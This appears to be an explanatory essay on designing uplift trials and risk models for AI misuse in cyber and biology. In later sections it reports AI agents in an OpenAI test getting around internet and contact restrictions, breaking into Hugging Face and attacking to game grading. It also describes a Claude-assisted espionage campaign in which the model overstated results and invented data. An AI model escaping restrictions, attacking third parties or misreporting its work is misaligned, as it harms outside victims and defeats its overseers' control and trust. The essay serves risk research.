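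Trained people are harder to recruit. One interviewee wanted to study practising lawyers but settled for law students because of the cost. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who worked on the Active Site trial, expects studies of expert teams working on novel weapons to be much harder still. Experts are scarce, and nobody has a procedure for defining success in unprecedented research. He wants pilots to begin now.

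### People who will not work without AI

A control arm needs people who are willing to do the task unaided, and researchers can no longer assume that software developers will be. METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who, according to Fortune, expected AI to speed up their work. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

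When METR began a second trial in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The trial had 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

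Holding back tasks like these reduces the measured benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 80 per cent on the other 30. The average saving is 31 per cent. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of about 19 per cent.

METR estimated that AI cut the time by 18 per cent for returning developers (interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger and regards the data as very weak evidence of its size. AI may not have been the only reason refusals increased, because METR also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour.

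In misuse trials, researchers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold tasks they would rather do with AI. They can still decline to join, or leave once they learn that they are in the control arm. Leaving is worse, because it makes the two arms differ after random assignment. Active Site saw no sign of this in its summer 2025 trial, where almost the same number of people left each arm. Most of its participants had hardly worked in a laboratory before, so they weren't used to having AI help there. Professional hackers are more like METR's developers in this respect, so trials that recruit them are likely to lose control participants sooner. This would hardly happen in a trial of an unfamiliar protein-design program.

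METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to tasks set by the researchers. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce the withholding of tasks, but it would make people more reluctant to join and lower the trial's power. Another remedy is to promise the control arm AI access after the study. Surveys don't require a control arm, but they are a poor substitute for trials. TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem* describes a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers thought that AI had roughly doubled their value to their employers. But in Meta's hacking study, participants' opinions of the model had almost no relation to the time it saved them.

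### Keeping the treatment fixed

One interviewee had planned a study around a public model that could run code, but it later began to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two consequences of such changes. If an update reaches every treatment participant at the same time, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the trial measures access to a changing product. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, they have received different treatments, and the average effect may not match the effect of either version.

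To keep a model from changing unnoticed during a study, providers could guarantee a fixed version and label every change. They could also give researchers a stored copy in a secure environment, without releasing it publicly. These steps need the company's cooperation, unless researchers can run the model themselves. An agent has more parts that can change, including its tools and the websites it visits, so keeping the model fixed would not be enough.

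Published reports often omit these details. One interviewee said that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues addresses the same problem in benchmark reports with 28 scored criteria. It doesn't yet cover uplift trials, though the paper gives some preliminary advice on them.

STREAM's criteria on the threat model, the graders and the human comparison group would apply to almost any AI system. But its reporting template for the AI itself asks for prompts, limits on the amount of text the model can take in, and similar settings, so a report on a protein-design program would need a different list. *Principles and Guidelines* sets out rules meant for any AI system, but it takes its examples from general-purpose AI and acknowledges that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI interact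 in ways the framework can't fully account for. Nobody had yet tested whether following these rules improves a trial.

### Why results expire

Researchers can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears, but a trial needs new participants each time. Developers launched four leading models during the Active Site trial, and almost six months then passed between the last laboratory session and publication. By then, the models tested were no longer the best available.

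In his METR article, Righetti argues that a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a long experiment, is a bigger obstacle to uplift trials than money. The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, and he puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about 0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at 2.9 million. Benchmarks can be reused, but not for long, because models surpass most of them within months. He favours permanent teams that companies could fund jointly or government institutes could run. Interviewees also suggested saving resources by having AI agents try out a task before people do, to expose faults in its design.

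Righetti accepts that a trial for every new model is infeasible. He proposes a trial about every six months, and more often later, with developers running benchmarks on each model in between. The trials would check whether benchmark scores reflect what people can achieve. For example, the Active Site participants had access to o3, which scores about 44 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer whose new model scored 45 per cent could cite the trial as some evidence about it. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which score 55 per cent or more, and finding out what novices can achieve with models that score this high would require a new trial.

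The trials would have to be more precise than Active Site's to serve this purpose. Its risk ratio was too uncertain to show that one score was safe and a slightly higher one was not. Participants also used several models, so researchers can't match the uplift to any one model's score. Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. That is true if everyone may use it, but measuring its effect separately would require another arm. He also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting as new models appear. This would shorten the delay, but only a few people would use each model.

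His proposal also depends on releases being reversible. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a later trial finds dangerous uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. The company must already have built and tested those safeguards, because that takes months. The argument fails if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, because it can't recall the copies. It also fails if the possible harm is too great to accept even briefly, or if the next trial is too far away.

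STREAM recommends that developers predict how a model's abilities may improve with better tools and techniques over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months if they intend to publish the weights. If another developer publishes a model that matches a closed one before the next trial ends, tightening the closed model's safeguards will no longer keep the public from getting those abilities.

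The neutrality claim is therefore right about the question and the measure. Researchers can ask of any AI how much it raises the chance that a given kind of person completes a given harmful task, and they can answer by counting successes. The treatment does not carry over in the same way, because it is a particular version of a system, with its interface, safeguards and user training. The result applies only to that treatment, the people who took part and the tools the control arm had at the time.

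## Measuring misuse risk when the AI does the work

An uplift trial counts how many people succeed at a task, so it needs people to attempt it. With a chatbot, a person always has to ask the questions and act on the answers. An agent can do most of the work itself, and in July 2026 a large group of agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had asked them to. How well an uplift trial works therefore depends on how much of the task is left for a person to do.

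It helps to separate advice, delegation and unrequested harm. Advice means a person does the task with an AI's help. Delegation means a person launches an agent that does the task. Unrequested harm is damage an agent causes that nobody wanted.

| | What researchers can assign at random | What uplift means |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | People, to work with or without the AI | The change in the share of people who succeed |
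| Delegation | People, to work with or without the agent | The change in what a person can bring about, including how often and at what cost |
| Unrequested harm | Runs of the agent, to different tasks, permissions or safeguards | Nothing, because nobody is trying to cause the harm |

Some cases fall between delegation and unrequested harm because supervisors delegate the research but not the harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* warns that agents with broad research goals, access to outside tools and little oversight might take dangerous steps that their supervisors neither requested nor expected.

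### Delegation in a real attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that people largely delegated to Claude. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

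Without a control group, nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the attackers would have breached with ordinary tools. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The case is weak evidence for that, because these attackers had ample resources and had built their own software around Claude. It is better evidence that delegating work to AI lets a few people pursue many targets at once, an advantage that a trial with one target per participant would miss.

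### Four arms and two levels of skill

To find out how much the operator and the agent each contribute, researchers could run a trial with four arms:

- a person with only the internet
- a person with a chatbot
- a person with an agent
- the agent alone, which a researcher starts with a fixed instruction

Researchers would randomly assign novices and experts separately to the three arms with people. In the agent-alone arm, they would run the agent many times with the same tasks, time limit and scoring. The invented success rates below show what they might find with a weaker and a stronger agent.

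| Arm | Weaker agent: novices | Weaker agent: experts | Stronger agent: novices | Stronger agent: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Chatbot | 10% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Agent | 35% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| Agent alone (no operator) | 30% | 30% | 95% | 95% |

The weaker agent gives novices an uplift of 33 percentage points over the internet alone, but they do only 5 points better than the agent alone. Experts using it do 40 points better than the agent alone, perhaps because they notice when it is stuck and redirect it. A developer that tested only the agent would see a success rate of 30 per cent and miss that a skilled attacker using it could reach 70 per cent.

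With the stronger agent, novices and experts succeed almost equally often. The uplift is 92 points for novices and 67 for experts, who gain less because they could already do more. Operators can also make an agent less successful, for instance by giving a vague instruction or stopping a run too early. In the computer-based biology trial, novices with AI scored lower than the best model did alone. Comparing the agent arm with the agent-alone arm would show whether this also happens with agents.

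The design would be expensive to run. With 40 people in each of the six human groups, it would need 240 participants, about 50% more than RAND recruited for its hacking trial.

### When people stop adding information

A developer could have predicted most of the results for the stronger agent without recruiting anyone. If the agent succeeds by itself 95 per cent of the time, a novice who can launch it with a similar instruction and leave it alone should do about as well. Since 2 per cent of novices succeed without AI and no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, the uplift must be between about 93 and 98 percentage points. A trial would give a less precise answer. If 38 of the 40 novices with the agent succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 83 to 99 per cent.

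This reasoning assumes that novices can launch the agent, and researchers can check that assumption in a day with a few dozen people. A new trial on the challenges that Claude Code solved for RAND would mostly measure whether people can launch the agent.

The human arms are still informative when the agent succeeds only some of the time, because a person may rescue a failing run or spoil a promising one. They also matter if the agent has safeguards, since people differ in how well they get around refusals. And experts often succeed without AI, so calculating their uplift requires measuring how often they do.

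### Why success per person becomes a poor measure

Someone working by hand may manage one serious attempt in a day, but someone with an agent can start ten runs at once. In 2026, AISI reported results of 3 successes in 10 attempts on its simulated attacks. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The result of a trial would therefore depend mostly on how many runs the researchers allowed. With the same agent and equally skilled people, the success rate would be 30 per cent if each participant had one run and about 97 per cent if each had ten.

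Repetition also hides differences between agents. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, so it looks hardly better than an agent with a 30 per cent rate when measured by the share of people who succeed. But it needs an average of 1.7 attempts per success, while the weaker agent needs 3.3, so an attacker using it could do twice as much damage for the same effort.

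The 97 per cent figure is also uncertain, because ten attempts are a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. At 7 per cent, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

### Whether attempts are independent

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Suppose an agent can always break into 30 per cent of networks and never into the rest. One attempt on a randomly chosen network still succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but ten attempts on that network are no more likely to succeed than one.

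Real tasks seem to fall between these extremes. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used records of a coding agent's four attempts at each of 500 programming tasks to estimate that it would complete 59.7 per cent of them with one attempt and 70.0 per cent with up to four. If every task had been equally difficult, four independent attempts would have completed about 97 per cent. The agent tended to complete easy tasks early, so later attempts went increasingly to hard ones. These were not attacks, but retries would also add less in attacks if some targets were harder than others.

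Attackers who don't care whom they hit can avoid this problem by moving on to another target. If they try ten randomly chosen networks once each, they have a 97 per cent chance of breaking into at least one, even if 30 per cent of networks always fall and the others never do. The same success rate is therefore more worrying when the attacker is a criminal who wants any ransom than when the attacker is a spy who wants one ministry's files. If the "handful" of successes in the campaign that Anthropic reported was four out of 30, a group with that success rate would have about a 99 per cent chance of breaching at least one of 30 randomly chosen targets.

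Later attempts may also have a better chance than the first because they can build on earlier progress. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another had made on the same target.

Defenders reduce what an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose that an attacker makes up to ten attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and has to stop as soon as the defenders notice a failed one. If they notice one failure in ten, the attacker's overall chance falls from 97 to about 80 per cent. If they notice half, it falls to 46 per cent, and if they notice all of them, to 30 per cent. In July 2026, AISI's simulated networks still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success rates on them are a poor basis for estimating what repeated attacks would achieve against a company that monitors its network.

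### Cost per success

Researchers can instead measure the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, this equals the cost of an attempt divided by that chance. At $100 an attempt, an agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time costs $333 per success, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time costs $167. Unlike the chance of at least one success, this measure shows the difference between the two agents, and under these assumptions it doesn't depend on how many attempts the researchers allow.

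Uplift is then a ratio of costs. If a hired expert charged $1,000 for the same attack and succeeded half the time, each success would cost $2,000 on average, six times as much as with the weaker of the two agents.

Some developers have already defined danger this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a threshold from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, that a model crosses if it makes attacks ten times cheaper. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped the measure for unknown reasons.

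When targets differ in difficulty, the cost per success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. In Huang's data, the average cost of a completed task rose from about $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four. Each additional completion cost about $3 on the second attempt and $10 on the fourth. A report should therefore give the cost per success for each number of attempts instead of a single average. It should also give the amount of computing used, because a price cut would otherwise look like a gain in ability.

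Researchers also have to decide which costs to count. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, includes the cost of running the model and of paid data services, but leaves out infrastructure and the time analysts spend checking the results. Checking can be a large part of an attacker's costs. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to verify its claims. Attackers also risk arrest, and researchers can't put a price on that risk by running a trial.

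If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, but researchers can still estimate a minimum. After ten failures in ten independent runs, the true success rate is probably below 26 per cent. At $100 a run, a success would then cost at least about $390.

### From success rates to expected harm

Even an accurate success rate or cost is only part of the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the risk into four terms:

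expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate to 4 per cent, doubles the number of attackers and triples the attempts each one makes, the expected harm rises to $120 million a year. A trial would correctly measure a risk ratio of 2, although expected harm had grown twelvefold.

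Murray and colleagues call the change in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" and the change in the number of attempts "volume uplift". They also discuss "target uplift", where attackers can take on larger or better-defended victims. A trial measures efficacy uplift most directly and the other kinds only in part.

| Term | What a trial can show | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
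| Number of attackers | Whether people without training can carry out the attack | How many people would want to |
| Attempts per attacker | The time and money each attempt takes | How far fear of arrest or a lack of infrastructure limits attackers |
| Probability of success | The success rate on the stand-in task, with and without AI | The success rate against real, defended targets |
| Harm per success | Almost nothing | Losses, repairs and indirect damage |

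Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They broke each attack into steps and multiplied the probabilities of passing each step, given success at the previous step. A trial that records where each participant stops could supply these probabilities. Murray and colleagues had no such data, so they asked experts to estimate how each term would change if an AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

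Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate various experts. According to the resulting risk models, the AI of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single term explained most of the increase. Some of the results are probably artefacts, such as the estimate that AI lowered the risk of espionage by leading states. The estimate fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI to cause friction, and partly because they gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than the baseline estimates had. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, the AI did cause friction by producing false findings, but the group still left most of the work to it.

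The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the harm per attack, than about probabilities of success. The simulated experts stayed within 6 per cent of the human estimates for probabilities on average, but were up to 70 per cent lower for quantities. Probabilities can't exceed 1, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, trials seem to provide the best evidence on the probability of success, which experts already agree about most, and better data on attackers' behaviour might reduce the uncertainty more than another trial would.

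The method also has trouble with attacks that don't happen today. If no beginner currently attacks a uranium-processing plant, the number of attackers without AI is zero, so the change can't be expressed as a ratio. Trials have the same problem when nobody in the control arm succeeds.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar model but combine the number of attackers and their attempts into one figure for attack volume. They also multiply the extra harm by a factor for how the developer releases the AI model. The factor is 1 when everyone has access through the company's servers and lower when access is restricted. It can be higher when the weights are published, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A trial with a safeguards-off model doesn't supply this factor, because it measures what people can do with access, not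 how many will get it. The values in the paper are Anterola and colleagues' own illustrative assumptions.

They want developers to define thresholds in terms of expected harm. The California and New York laws they cite define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A success rate can't show whether a model meets such a definition. But for biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any number.

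### Work that still needs human hands

An AI agent that plans a hacking attack can also carry it out, but in biology someone still has to handle the materials. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) shows how the work can be divided. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, asked GPT-5 to improve a standard procedure for joining and copying DNA, using a harmless system. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations of the joining step. Scientists carried them out and returned the results, which GPT-5 used for its next proposals. Together with a change to a later step, the best variation produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

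The figure of 79 compares two procedures carried out by the same trained people. It doesn't measure human uplift, because no control group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5. The experiment shows that people can delegate some of the thinking in laboratory work while doing the practical part themselves, but not whether a novice could carry out the improved procedure.

OpenAI and its partners also had a robot run an early version of the improved procedure. The gain over the standard procedure was similar for the robot (2.1 times) and for people (2.4 times), but the robot's yields were about ten times lower. Reporting only relative gains would have hidden how much yield was lost in the robot's handling.

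Repeating an attempt is also slower in a laboratory. OpenAI chose this system partly because each experiment took only one or two days. Ten attempts at something harder could take months of someone's time, and an attacker can't start them all at once without more people and equipment. Success per person therefore remains a useful measure in biology.

Hands-on lab work has no direct equivalent of the trial arm in which an AI agent works alone, but researchers could replace that arm with a trained technician who follows the AI's instructions exactly and adds no judgement. If novices with the same AI did much worse than the technician, their lack of manual skill would be holding them back. If the technician also failed, the AI's instructions would be the more likely cause.

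The technician arm would also resemble hiring a laboratory to do the work. But a laboratory may ask questions or refuse the order, and a trial of skill can't measure how often that would happen. Homeland Security News Wire reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

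### Harm that nobody requested

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and, in most tests, without contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find solutions to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages.

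OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company's staff wanted to measure the models' abilities, and no user was trying to break into anything. Human uplift is a change in what people achieve, so it is undefined here. The result of a trial comparing people with and without these models would not have shown that the agents might do this.

Researchers can still run randomised experiments by randomising runs of the agent instead of people. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. It concluded that impossible tasks with no safe way to give up contributed to the behaviour. The figure fits that explanation, but agents with unsolved tasks may also have kept working longer, giving them more time to find the message board. An experiment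 in a sealed simulation could assign some runs to solvable tasks and others to impossible ones, and give half of each the option to stop without a penalty. Researchers would then measure the share of runs in which the agent went outside its permitted scope.

Agents that communicate can't count as separate observations. If 1,200 agents share one message board, a single discovery can change what they all do, so the evidence is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Researchers would need many isolated groups and would have to randomise whole groups, as they would with school classes.

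The four-term model also needs to change. The number of runs replaces the number of attackers and their attempts, and is much easier to estimate because a developer can read it from its own records. But the probability that a run causes a serious incident may be very small and still matter. If one run in 100,000 causes a serious incident, a company with a million runs a day can expect ten incidents daily. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 independent runs without an incident. The tests would also have to resemble real use. In July, agents reasoned about how the test would grade them, and some kept attacking because they thought a correct answer alone would not count, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

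### Trials with people or tests against defenders

One view is that developers should keep human trials as a standard part of their assessments. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that AI systems become dangerous only through the intentions and actions of the people who use them, so researchers need to observe what those people do. Observing them can also show where a safeguard would help and how to encourage beneficial uses. Murray and colleagues relied on expert estimates but say that, ideally, controlled uplift studies would measure the quantities they need.

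They also explain why they didn't use trials. Trials are costly, and some are practically impossible, since nobody can recruit the staff of a leading intelligence service to attack real espionage targets. Trials can also test only existing systems, while estimates based on benchmarks can extend to future ones. The counterargument is that such estimates need to be checked against real results, and trials with people are one of the few ways to do that.

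Others would shift effort in cyber security to testing AI alone against active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argued for this after the agent solved all of RAND's challenges, and AISI expects undefended networks to become too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes such a test, in which an AI attacker faces the same simulated network with and without AI defenders.

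These tests have problems of their own. The consultancy Booz Allen had models attack a defended network without supporting software, to measure the models alone. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, but the ranking may be of little use to defenders because real attackers will add whatever software helps. The Next Web's headline was *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

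Testing the agent alone is cheap, and the result is a sensible guide to which kind of test to run next. If the agent fails or succeeds only sometimes, a trial can show whether people working with it succeed more often. If it nearly always succeeds, the money for recruiting attackers would be better spent on defenders. Human trials remain necessary for laboratory work, where an agent can't finish the task.

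Researchers could still run human trials after moving to defended networks, because the defenders are people. They could have the same agent attack many copies of a network and randomly assign the teams defending them to work with or without AI. Human uplift would be how much more often the teams with AI stopped the attack.
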